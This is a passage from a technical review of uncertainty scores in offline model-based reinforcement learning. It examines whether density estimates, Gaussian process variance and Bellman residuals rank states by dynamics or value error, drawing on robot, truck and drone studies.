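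They describe their density as a proxy for coverage, not a direct measure of the dynamics model's accuracy. One reason is that the density leaves out the current state. Suppose the hopper's torso is 1.4 metres up in mid-hop, and the model predicts that 0.008 seconds later it will be at 1.2 metres with the foot on the ground. The robot can't fall that far in one step, but the density will still be high if the landing pose and the action are both common in the data.

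### Why the likelihood scales differ

The estimators produce very different numbers for the same data. The table shows the average negative log-density Tumay and colleagues report on held-out data.

| Dataset | KDE | VAE | RealNVP | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9 | 5.2 | −6.6 | 71.5 | 32.9 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 5.8 | 258.4 | 355,134 | −8.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 2.9 | −21.3 | 750,839 | −18.0 |
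| Medical | 4.3 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 30,221 | 80.4 |

Some of the differences are harmless. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the units and can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm negative. Recording all 14 of the hopper's numbers in units ten times smaller would raise every score by $14\ln 10\approx 32$ without changing the ranking. KDE's low scores probably have a similar explanation. A properly normalised Gaussian bump of width 1 in 14 dimensions can't give a score below about 12.9, so the reported 0.4 seems to leave out a constant.

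Other differences can change the ranking. The VAE and the diffusion model give only a bound on the log-density, and its distance from the true value can vary between queries. Using a subset of the diffusion steps adds another approximation, which Tumay and colleagues say causes that model's enormous scores. A few extreme values can also dominate an average. RealNVP's 258 on the hopper may come from a small number of transitions to which it assigns almost no probability.

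### GORMPO's detection test

Tumay and colleagues tested the estimators on medium-expert data for the three D4RL robots, after removing 22 to 27.5 per cent of the samples from a region they chose by action size and reward. They also used records from 379 patients on a mechanical heart pump.

The test measured how well each estimator could tell five random trajectories per dataset from copies with Gaussian noise of mean $\mu$ added to every observation and action. RealNVP was the best detector on Hopper and Walker2d, the VAE on HalfCheetah, and the neural ODE on the medical data. The diffusion model was the worst on the robots because it gave the originals and the copies nearly the same likelihoods.

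KDE ordered the two groups well, but its accuracy was close to chance because its threshold was badly placed. Tumay and colleagues set every threshold to reject 1 per cent of the validation data, but the neural ODE's threshold rejected about half of the original robot samples. A score that orders samples well can therefore still be a poor basis for a stopping rule.

This tests novelty detection. It never runs the dynamics model, so the results would be the same however accurate that model was. The altered samples are also unlike a model's typical mistakes. Shifting all 14 of the hopper's numbers by $\mu$ moves a sample about $3.7\mu$, raising the torso, bending every joint and speeding up every movement at once. A dynamics model that misjudges a landing might get only the foot's velocity wrong.

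We can infer little about a score's rank correlation with error even if it detects shifted samples perfectly. Suppose half of the test samples are shifted, and a score separates them perfectly from the rest but orders samples at random within each half. If every shifted sample has a larger model error than every original one, $\rho$ is about 0.75. If the shift has no effect on model error, $\rho$ is about 0. In the first case, when a fraction $q$ of the samples is shifted, $\rho$ is about $3q(1-q)$, which falls to 0.27 if only a tenth are shifted.

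The D4RL simulators would have allowed a direct test, because the replay method of Lu and colleagues measures the true error of each imagined step without requiring anyone to decide which steps count as novel. Tumay and colleagues used artificial noise instead because they considered a controlled detection experiment on model rollouts difficult.

### Does better detection lead to better policies?

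Tumay and colleagues also added each density penalty to two training algorithms. MBPO trains a policy inside a learned model without an uncertainty penalty, while MOBILE already penalises disagreement between several models. The table gives the hopper's returns over three runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Density penalty | Added to MOBILE | Added to MBPO |
|---|---|---|
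| None | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 4.8 ± 3.2 |
| KDE | 95.2 ± 30.0 | 8.9 ± 12.9 |
| VAE | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.7 |
| RealNVP | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 10.0 ± 9.0 |
| Diffusion | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 8.7 |
| Neural ODE | 112.9 ± 0.6 | 5.1 ± 3.9 |

On the hopper, RealNVP was the best detector and the diffusion model was the worst, yet the diffusion model had the highest return with MBPO and tied for the highest with MOBILE. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's very low likelihoods pushed its penalty close to the maximum, which kept the policy near the data. If so, the high return came from general caution rather than from ranking states well. On the medical data, the diffusion model's penalty stayed at zero throughout training.

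The mismatch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single failed run may explain the whole difference. Two runs at 113 and one at about 60 would produce almost exactly RealNVP's result with MOBILE.

On the other datasets, the best of the five detectors also produced the policy with the highest return, and Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally helps. But the margins are often small. With MOBILE on Walker2d, RealNVP scored 118.0 ± 2.7, and three of the other estimators scored 117.0. The researchers also tuned the strength of each penalty by running policies in the evaluation environment, so the returns partly reflect how well a penalty could be tuned. In the medical experiment, that environment was a learned model of patients, so the returns there don't show how the policies would affect real patients.

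### Diffusion reconstruction error

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, avoid computing a likelihood. They add noise of size $\sigma$ to an action, use a diffusion model $D$ to remove it in a single step, and measure how far the result is from the original action:

$$u(s,a)=\lVert a-D(a+\sigma\varepsilon,\,\sigma,\,s)\rVert$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. The network has learned to restore recorded actions, so it tends to pull an unusual action towards the ones in the dataset, and the error is large. A second diffusion model does the same for states.

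This score behaves much like a density score. On an artificial distribution with a known density, its Pearson correlation with the true negative log-density was 0.97. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, where the true density is unknown, its correlation with a VAE's estimate was 0.78. Neither figure involves dynamics error, and a score that correlates with density may not correlate with error. For example, if the correlation between density and error were 0.6, a score whose correlation with density was 0.78 could still be uncorrelated with error.

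The detection tests again used artificial noise, this time added to actions. The score separated original from altered actions at 0.964 for noise of size 0.5 and at 1.0 for noise of size 5, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The larger noise is easy to detect because the robots' torques must lie between −1 and 1, and most of the altered actions would fall outside that range. With the smaller noise, the detector caught only 58 per cent of the altered actions at its threshold.

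Wang and colleagues also compared scores on a toy task in which an agent moves along a line. An ensemble of dynamics models often had low disagreement outside the data, which they count as a failure. But if each action adds a step to the agent's position, the models may have learned that rule and agreed because their predictions were accurate. The comparison doesn't include the models' true errors, so it can't show whether the ensemble failed or the models generalised well.

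In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five dynamics models for HalfCheetah and treated a prediction as unreliable if the models disagreed more than they did on 99 per cent of the dataset. Fewer than 5 per cent of actions failed this check during training, and adding the check did not improve returns. They take this as a sign that the model generalises fairly well to moderately unfamiliar actions, which would mean that an action can be novel without having a large prediction error. They acknowledge, though, that five models may be too few to reveal the uncertainty. They don't report how the reconstruction error correlates with true dynamics error or value error.

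### The closest direct evidence

*DOMAIN* (2023) plots a learned model's error in a toy problem with one state variable and one action variable, where the recorded actions leave some regions empty. As expected, the error is fairly low in the covered regions and larger in the empty ones. This doesn't show whether density ranks the errors within either kind of region.

The replay tests of Qiao and colleagues are more informative. Distance on state and action had a rank correlation of 0.63, and a nearest-neighbour density score would have the same correlation because it ranks transitions in the same order. The estimated count of similar pairs reached 0.83. The correlation for a flow or a VAE could be near either figure or outside that range, and only a direct test would show which.

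A density score can also mislead an agent over longer periods. An agent that always picks the action with the most familiar next state can still reach a state from which it can't avoid leaving the data. For a hopper, this could be a familiar lean that has already gone too far to correct. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) combines density with the system's dynamics so that the agent can look for actions that keep it near the data over time.

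### A model's own predictive density

The scores above estimate how common a transition or an action is in the data. A dynamics model that outputs a Gaussian gives a different density, $\hat p(s'|s,a)$, over the robot's next state. Its predicted standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$ can serve as a single-model score. On loose gravel that the data covers well, for example, the input density is high and $\sigma$ should be high too. In an unfamiliar state the input density is low, but $\sigma$ could be large or small because no training data constrains it there.

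Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this score on the hopper. Their autoregressive model predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, and each prediction can use the earlier ones:

$$\hat p(s'|s,a)=\prod_j \hat p_j\big(s'_j\,|\,s'_1,\dots,s'_{j-1},s,a\big)$$

This helps when parts of the state depend on each other, as a joint's angle and velocity do. The baselines are an ordinary network that predicts each part independently and an ensemble of three such networks. The table shows the results on the medium dataset.

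| Model | Likelihood ratio | Calibration error | Variance explained, 1 step | Variance explained, 10 steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1,473 | 0.056 | 0.9996 | 0.959 | 67.0 |
| Single ordinary network | 1,322 | 0.117 | 0.9998 | 0.994 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 341 | 0.233 | 0.9953 | 0.930 | 14.1 |

The calibration error is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each recorded outcome, the researchers calculate the model's predicted probability of a value that low or lower. If the predicted distributions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The statistic is the largest departure from that even spread. The ensemble's probabilities cluster around 0.5, which means it overestimates its own error.

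Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. If the errors across the whole dataset followed a single Gaussian, a model could predict the same $\sigma$ everywhere and be perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores couldn't rank transitions by error. Conversely, dividing all of the ensemble's standard deviations by a suitable constant could improve its calibration without changing their order.

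The likelihood ratio, which compares the model's likelihood with that of a simple Gaussian baseline, is somewhat better evidence. Between two equally accurate models, the one whose $\sigma$ follows the size of its errors gets the higher likelihood. But as Benechehab and colleagues define the metric, the autoregressive model is given the true values of the earlier parts of the next state when it predicts the later ones, whereas in a rollout it has only its own predictions. The test transitions also came from the same dataset as the training data, so they don't show how $\sigma$ behaves in unfamiliar states.

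Benechehab and colleagues then correlated these metrics with the agents' returns. On the medium dataset, the likelihood ratio and calibration both had a rank correlation of 1.0 with return, which they attribute to the autoregressive model's ability to represent its own errors. This correlation is across models, not states, and their tables list only three models, so a perfect rank correlation would occur by chance one time in six. On the random dataset, the published averages give a rank correlation of −0.5 for both metrics, because the ensemble had the worst calibration and likelihood but the highest return.

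*MetaKoopman* (2026) reports the Pearson correlation between predicted uncertainty and squared error over 100,000 randomly chosen states. Its model represents a system's motion as a linear map on transformed states, and treats that map as uncertain. The correlation was 0.68 on truck data, 0.72 on a simulated four-legged robot with disabled joints, and 0.69 on HalfCheetah running on slopes, compared with 0.58, 0.59 and 0.63 for the next-best method. These figures pool different trajectories and time steps, and the comparison doesn't include rank correlations, which can differ substantially from Pearson correlations. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, for example, an ensemble's disagreement on one-step forecasts had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with error but a rank correlation of 0.83.

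## Does Gaussian process variance rank states by error, and what do robot data show?

GP variance may rank states by error on some robots, but there is little evidence. The closest to a direct test on hardware used an autonomous truck, where a variance closely related to a GP's had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with squared error. Other robot studies report whether the uncertainty intervals have the right width, or whether the variance is larger away from the training data. A score can pass either test without ranking states by error.

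### Ground truth on a physical robot

On a real robot, researchers can measure errors only in states that the robot actually reaches, which are usually the ones its operators thought were safe. They can set a simulator to almost any imagined state and read off the true next one, but they can't start a drone in mid-air at a chosen speed, tilt and rotor speed. In *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, for example, Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023) trained a model of a six-rotor drone on 203 seconds of manual flight. The drone's top speed was 2.7 metres per second, but it flew slower than 1.71 for 95 per cent of the time. Any correlation measured on such data would mostly describe gentle flight.

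The "true" state is also an estimate, which the drone's flight controller computes from onboard motion sensors and a camera-based motion-capture system that measures position. Velocities are especially uncertain. If position readings have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, a speed computed from two readings 0.01 seconds apart has a standard deviation of about 0.14 metres per second. A filter reduces this noise by combining many readings, but it also smooths out abrupt changes, where the learned model may be most wrong. Motion capture works only in a space fitted with cameras, and it doesn't measure contact forces or road friction.

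Researchers can't replay states, so they usually test on trajectories held out from training. These often come from the same operator flying in the same way, so they cover a narrow range of states, which tends to lower the correlation. Researchers can also withhold a whole region or task, such as by training on dry roads and testing on ice. This widens the range, but a score can then correlate strongly with error just by separating the two groups, as with the D4RL medium-expert data.

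Researchers can also measure a GP's error against a detailed simulator instead of a real robot. *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling* (2026) states that drone simulators often fail to reproduce real flight conditions, and that a full airflow simulation can take about a million CPU hours for a single case. The paper uses a faster tool that takes about a minute per case. Error measured against such a tool does not include the tool's own mistakes.

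### Coverage, distance and ranking

Papers on robot uncertainty often fail to distinguish three claims. The first, coverage, is that the intervals contain the truth at the stated rate. For a Gaussian, this means that 68 per cent of errors fall within one predicted standard deviation. The second is that the variance is higher, on average, away from the training data. The third is that predictions with higher variance tend to have larger errors, and a stopping rule depends on this claim.

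The table shows six invented predictions of a robot arm's position. Each score is a predicted standard deviation in centimetres and satisfies exactly one of the three claims.

| Prediction | True error (cm) | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Near the data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Near the data | 4.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Far from the data | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
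| Far from the data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Far from the data | 2.0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Score A is constant. Four of the six errors are within 1 centimetre, so its coverage is 67 per cent, which is almost exactly right. But a constant score can't rank the errors, so its rank correlation with error is undefined. Score B rises away from the data, yet none of the errors fall within its intervals and its rank correlation is −0.29. Score C ranks the errors perfectly, but its intervals are ten times too narrow to contain them.

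Another way to measure ranking is to discard the predictions with the highest scores and see how far the average error falls. Discarding the top two by score C lowers the average from 1.27 to 0.4 centimetres. Discarding two by score B raises it to about 1.45. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of chemical models, turns this into a single number:

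$$\text{AUSE}=\frac{1}{\text{MAE}}\int_0^1\big[\text{MAE}_U(\alpha)-\text{MAE}_V(\alpha)\big]\,d\alpha$$

Here MAE is the mean absolute error over all predictions. $\text{MAE}_U(\alpha)$ is the MAE after discarding the fraction $\alpha$ of predictions with the highest uncertainty scores, and $\text{MAE}_V(\alpha)$ is the MAE after discarding the fraction with the largest true errors. A perfect ranking gives zero. Unlike Spearman's $\rho$, this measure penalizes misplacing a large error more than misplacing a small one, which suits a robot that can tolerate small errors.

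*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds to the confusion by using "calibration" to mean the Spearman correlation between a policy's average uncertainty on a task and its success rate on that task. This correlation measures how well uncertainty ranks whole tasks by success, not how well it ranks individual states by prediction error.

### Intervals that hardly vary

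Real systems also use constant intervals like score A. *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) trains a network to correct a simple motion model, then compares its predictions with motion capture. It finds an error range at the 95 per cent level using conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the sizes of measured errors. As the paper defines it, the range doesn't depend on the robot's speed or command, so it can't rank states.

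A common test for GP models in robotics uses 48,933 readings from the SARCOS robot arm. The model takes 21 inputs, the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints, and predicts the seven torques that produced the motion. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports its main method's mean squared error and average negative log-likelihood on these data, but neither measures whether predictions with higher variance have larger errors.

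The likelihood does allow an indirect check. If a model predicts the same variance $v$ for every torque, its average negative log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{\text{MSE}}{2v}$$

The best constant is $v=\text{MSE}$, which gives $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\,\text{MSE})+\tfrac12$. The table compares this with the reported results for three versions of the model, which differ in how much each layer may stretch distances.

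| Stretch limit per layer | Mean squared error | Reported negative log-likelihood | Same error, one constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.023 | −0.470 | −0.467 |
| 1.0 | 0.022 | −0.485 | −0.489 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | −0.363 | −0.369 |

The last two columns agree to within the rounding of the mean squared error. By this measure, the GP's intervals are no better than intervals of one fixed width. The calculation assumes that the paper reports both results in the same units. The close match in all three rows supports this assumption.

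The paper's data split probably explains much of this. It assigns individual torque values to training or testing at random, half to each, so when the model predicts the torque at one joint, it has usually trained on some of the other joints' torques at the same instant. Almost every test point is therefore close to the training data, and the GP variance is small compared with the noise variance. The model adds the two when predicting a measured torque. Suppose the noise variance is 0.02 and the GP variance ranges from 0.0005 to 0.002. The total then ranges only from 0.0205 to 0.022, even though the GP variance varies fourfold. The GP variance could still rank the errors, because adding a constant doesn't change the order, but the likelihood would barely reflect it. A better test would withhold whole movements and compute the rank correlation directly.

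### Fitted length scales and learned kernels

With a fixed kernel, GP variance doesn't depend on the observed outcomes. *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) uses this property to let a planner calculate the variance everywhere before the robots take any measurements.

Fitting the kernel to the outcomes gives them some influence. An engineer can give each input its own length scale $\ell_j$:

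$$k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big)$$

Fitting a Gaussian process tends to give a long length scale to an input that has little effect on the outcome, so differences in that input hardly affect the variance. This solves the earlier problem of a hopper whose distance from the data grows as it runs along a flat track.

Fitting the kernel can also remove a needed warning. Suppose a braking model takes a truck's speed and the road temperature as inputs, and all its data come from dry roads between 5 and 25 degrees. Temperature hardly matters in that range, so the fit might give it a length scale of 200 degrees. For a single noiseless training point at 15 degrees and a query at −10 degrees with the same speed, the variance is then 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a length scale of 10 degrees, it would be 0.998. The fitted kernel is more sensible for dry roads,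 but its variance gives almost no sign that the training data include no icy roads.

The relative sizes of the length scales matter more for ranking than their overall size. With one training point, multiplying every length scale by the same number changes all the variances but not their order. With many points, the order can change too, but often the main change is in the width of the intervals. Tuning the overall length scale to get the right coverage may therefore do little to improve the ranking.

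A learned kernel is more flexible because it measures distance between a network's features. If the data include icy roads, the network could learn to stretch distances near freezing, where a small change in temperature has a large effect on braking. Without such data, it may discard temperature altogether, a failure called feature collapse. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that summarising the data with a subset of points may keep this kind of kernel from becoming overconfident, but offers this only as a possible explanation for one of its results.

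The SARCOS table doesn't show whether limiting the stretch improves ranking. A limit of 1.0 gives the best likelihood, but the constant-variance column improves by about as much, so more accurate predictions explain the gain.

### The truck

The truck study, *MetaKoopman*, provides more direct evidence. Its team drove a 17-metre, 37.5-ton tractor and trailer on test tracks, public highways and icy proving grounds. The dataset contains over 10 hours of driving. The state consists of seven numbers, including the truck's velocities and accelerations, the angle between tractor and trailer, and the slip angle of the front wheels.

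The model predicts motion with an uncertain linear map on learned features $z$, and updates that map from the last stretch of driving. The predicted uncertainty for one step is

$$\hat\Psi\,\big(1+z^{\top}S^{-1}z\big),\qquad S=S_0+\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}$$

where $S_0$ comes from earlier training and the $z_i$ are features from the recent driving. (The paper prints the formula without the inverse, apparently a slip, since the uncertainty would then grow as data accumulate.) The term $z^{\top}S^{-1}z$ is the variance of a GP with a linear kernel on learned features, measured in units of the noise. It is large when the current features are unlike both the recent driving and the conditions that the prior covers.

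The other factor, $\hat\Psi$, includes the scatter left over after the linear map is fitted to the recent driving data, so it grows when the model has recently fitted badly. If the truck passes from snow to polished ice, $\hat\Psi$ can rise even though speed and steering look familiar, which an ordinary GP variance can't do. The paper doesn't report a correlation for either factor alone, so the result doesn't show how well the GP-like part would rank errors by itself.

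The full score had a higher correlation (0.68) than the other methods, but the test compares each score with its own model's errors, and the models differ in accuracy. A Bayesian neural network had the lowest correlation, 0.48, and about five times MetaKoopman's prediction loss on the truck data. The test therefore compares whole systems, and the same variance might correlate more or less strongly with another model's errors.

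MetaKoopman describes these correlations as evidence of well-calibrated uncertainty, but a correlation doesn't depend on a score's scale, so they show nothing about coverage. They also don't establish a fine-grained ranking. Suppose a tenth of the states were on ice, the average squared error was 20 times as large there, and the errors were Gaussian. A score that recorded only "ice" or "not ice" would then have a Pearson correlation of about 0.53 with the squared error in one state variable, and about 0.86 with the average over seven independent ones. A correlation of 0.68 could therefore come mostly from telling slippery roads from dry ones, which would be useful to a driver but wouldn't identify the most dangerous moments on the ice.

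The ground truth for the truck's state comes from onboard sensors, and the team filtered out fluctuations faster than 5 cycles per second. A wheel that loses grip within a twentieth of a second would therefore appear to slip more gradually, both in the training data and in the data used to measure error. The team has not released the truck data, so others can't compute the rank correlation or test the score separately on each surface.

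### Good ranking with poor coverage

The ensemble in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* is a real example of score C. It predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and was tested on ten 20-second episodes. These seem to be simulated, since the records at each reset match what the Isaac Lab simulator writes. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with total error, though this figure pools the steps of each forecast. Only 4.6 per cent of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, instead of the expected 68 per cent.

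Correcting the coverage would require multiplying the standard deviation by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 at 100 steps. Using a separate multiplier for each forecast length brought coverage at one standard deviation close to its target. But at 100 steps, two standard deviations still covered only 84 per cent of the errors instead of 95, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

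The same study tested a single-model score, the standard deviation $\sigma$ that each network predicts for its own output. In the released model it was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error at the first step. The training code explains why. It draws a random prediction from the network's Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$, which on average equals

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

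The network can always reduce this loss by shrinking $\sigma$, however wrong its mean $\mu$ is. On artificial data with noise that varied 25-fold, a network trained this way predicted a $\sigma$ that was about 22 times too small and didn't track the changes in noise. Training with a likelihood instead made the average predicted $\sigma$ almost exactly right. A predicted variance can therefore be wrong because of one line in the training code, even if the idea behind the score is sound.

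### Variance that rises away from the data

Djeumou and colleagues designed their drone model so that its uncertainty score rises with distance from the training data. The model is a neural stochastic differential equation, which predicts a state's average motion with one network and the size of its random fluctuations with another. Training pushes the fluctuations to a local minimum at every recorded point and makes them grow around it, up to a maximum that the researchers choose. Because the fluctuations level off, the score can't distinguish well between two states that are both far from the data.

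One study mapped Gaussian process variance and true error for a simulated weight on a spring, using five noisy five-second runs as training data. The variance was low near the data and high elsewhere, as intended, but the error was only slightly higher away from the data. The study compared the maps by eye and did not report a correlation.

Djeumou and colleagues cut a held-out flight of the real drone into one-second segments, which their model predicted better than a conventional model with fitted physical parameters. They don't compare the uncertainty score with the error on those segments. They then used the model to fly a figure-of-eight at up to 3.6 metres per second and tilts of up to 32 degrees, well beyond the training flights. The drone stayed within about 15 centimetres of its path on average. The score should have been high at those speeds, but the model was still good enough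 to fly with, probably because it includes the equations of rigid-body motion, which still hold at higher speeds.

Good tracking is weaker evidence than accurate prediction, though, because the controller corrects its plan whenever a new state estimate arrives. The drone's score also takes only velocity and rotation rate as inputs, so a motor command the model had never seen would leave the score unchanged at an ordinary speed.

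Suh and colleagues tested their distance penalty on a robot that pushes a box. They collected 750 transitions from about 100 demonstrations and used motion-capture markers on the box as the state. Without the penalty, the predicted markers drifted out of shape during the rollout, whereas with it they stayed roughly the right distances apart and the predictions became more stable. This shows that staying near the data helped the planner, but the researchers don't report whether distance from the data ranked predictions by error.

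Their set-up does allow a partial check on error without replay, because the box is rigid and the distance between any two markers never changes. If the model predicts that two markers will be 2 centimetres farther apart than they really are, at least one predicted position must be wrong by 1 centimetre or more. A researcher could compute this minimum error for any imagined state and compare it with the uncertainty score. The check would miss predictions that keep the box's shape but put it in the wrong place.

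### Predicting the error itself

A GP can also learn from measured errors directly. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, did this with a seven-jointed arm that waters a plant. The arm's dynamics model assumes that water poured above the pot lands in it, which is often false when leaves are in the way. The researchers executed pours, measured how far each outcome differed from the model's prediction, and fitted a GP to those differences. The planner may use the model only where

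$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)<d_{\max}$$

Here $\mu$ is the GP's estimate of the model's error and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about that estimate. They set $d_{\max}$ to 0.1 and, for testing, $\beta$ to about 2.

Including the mean $\mu$ makes this score quite different from one based on variance alone. If the arm pours onto the leaves ten times and spills each time, the variance there falls with every pour because the GP has more data, so the pours would look increasingly safe by variance alone. But $\mu$ stays high, so the planner avoids the region.

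LaGrassa and colleagues measured how often the rule accepted accurate transitions and how often it rejected inaccurate ones. Both rates depend on a single error limit, so they don't show whether the score correctly ranks errors on the same side of that limit. They give more weight to the rejection rate for inaccurate transitions, since the planner needs only enough safe actions to reach its goal. An earlier method, in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* (2022), also treats underestimating an error as worse than overestimating it.

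This approach needs real failures to learn from, and they are slow to collect. Each pour took about three minutes to set up, plan and carry out. The researchers tested only five planning problems per round, so one success or failure changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. They also measured the plant's position only through its pot, so a leaf could move without changing the recorded state. The GP treats the resulting differences as noise, and the planner may then reject safe actions. In one case, the planner excluded an area where the arm had already poured accurately, because a nearby pour had gone wrong.

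## Do the scores rank states by value error?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a distance score, a density score or GP variance ranks states by true value error. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test on two simulated tasks of a score that falls between single-model and ensemble methods. Other studies of value uncertainty judge their scores by the agent's returns or by how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs. The correlations with dynamics error don't show whether the scores track value error, because an agent's value estimates can be badly wrong even when its dynamics model is perfect.

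### Measuring the true value

A researcher can measure dynamics error at a state with one simulator step. To measure value error there, they must take the chosen action and then follow a fixed policy until the remaining rewards add little to the return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steady rewards, the first 459 steps account for 99 per cent of the return. If the policy is partly random, they must also repeat the run and average the returns. Measuring dynamics error at 10,000 states therefore takes 10,000 steps, while measuring value error with 16 runs from each state takes about 73 million.

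The policy must stay fixed because the true value depends on it. An agent's policy changes during training, so returns collected under an earlier policy are the wrong reference for the current value network. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) describes value error as often unmeasurable, because computing the true value requires access to the environment.

An average over a few runs is still a noisy reference, and the noise lowers any correlation measured against it. Let $\Delta=\hat Q-Q^\pi$ be the signed value error, and let $\eta$ be the noise in the average return. The researcher observes $\Delta-\eta$ instead of $\Delta$. If the noise is independent of both the true error and the quantity that predicts it, then

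$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R},\qquad R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)+\operatorname{Var}(\eta)}$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the measured error. Suppose that the true errors have a standard deviation of 10 across states, and that single returns from the same state have a standard deviation of 23. Averaging 16 returns reduces the noise to about 5.8, which gives a reliability of 0.75. Even a perfect predictor of the signed error would then have a measured correlation of only 0.87, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.52. With one run per state, the upper limit would be 0.40.

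Uncertainty scores predict the size of an error but not its sign, which makes the problem worse. If the errors and the noise in this example are Gaussian, even a score that equals the true absolute error has a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured absolute error. At a state where the value estimate is exactly right, the noise alone produces an average apparent absolute error of about 4.6.

Noise can also make a score look better than it is. Near the hopper's tilt limit, some runs may last 1,000 steps while others end almost at once, so the average return is noisier there. A score that is high near the limit would then correlate with the measured error even if the value estimates were correct. Splitting the runs into two halves, with average returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, and using the product $(\hat Q-G_1)(\hat Q-G_2)$ could remove this bias. The product's expected value is $\Delta^2$ because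 the noise in the two halves is independent, but individual products are still noisy and can be negative.

### The Bellman residual as a substitute

A much cheaper quantity is the Bellman residual, also called the Bellman error. It compares a value estimate with the reward plus the estimate for the next state:

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a')\big]$$

In a simulator without noise, and with a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, one recorded transition is enough to compute it. The true value function has a residual of zero everywhere, so a small residual may seem to indicate an accurate estimate. However, the residual depends on the value errors at two successive states:

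$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

If the value errors at a state and the next state have the same sign and similar size, they largely cancel in the Bellman residual. With $\gamma=0.99$, a value network that overestimates every state by 100 has a residual of 1 everywhere. A network that is too high or too low by 1 at random at each state also has an average residual of about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, over the states a policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times the average residual.

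A second problem is that missing data can hide value errors. Suppose that all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and that the dataset contains only one transition, from state A to state B. A network can assign 99 to A and 100 to B. The residual at A is then $99-0.99\times100=0$, although the value there is wrong by 99. The dataset has no transition that starts at B, so it provides no residual for checking the value of 100.

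Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. They trained value networks to evaluate an expert policy, using data from increasingly noisy versions of that policy. They used two training methods. Bellman residual minimisation reduces the residual directly, while fitted Q-evaluation fits each estimate to a target from a temporarily frozen copy of the network. The table shows the results for the hopper, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

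| Noise in the data policy | Residual minimisation: squared residual | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared residual | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 95.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |

Among the networks that Fujimoto and colleagues trained by residual minimisation, the Pearson correlation between residual and value error was 0.74 to 0.99 when tested on the expert's own data, but −0.83 to −0.46 on data with a noise level of 0.1. On the noisiest data, residual minimisation had a squared residual more than 700 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but a value error almost three times as large.

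These correlations compare whole networks. For individual states, the best evidence is an experiment in which Fujimoto and colleagues trained on a single 1,000-step trajectory with no relevant transitions missing. On the hopper, residual minimisation gave an average residual of 0.07 and an average value error of 5.54. The two can differ so much because the residual is small where successive states have similar errors, even if those errors are large, as their plots of a HalfCheetah trajectory show. Ranking states by residual would make the value estimates for these states look accurate.

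In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky et al. (2022) argue that Bellman residuals can still be useful, and that earlier work estimated and used them incorrectly. Their method estimates the expected squared residual more accurately, and they report good results on Atari games. But they use it to choose between trained models rather than to rank states, and errors that neighbouring states share would still cancel in a more accurate residual.

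Although a single residual is a poor guide, the residuals along a policy's future path determine the value error exactly:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

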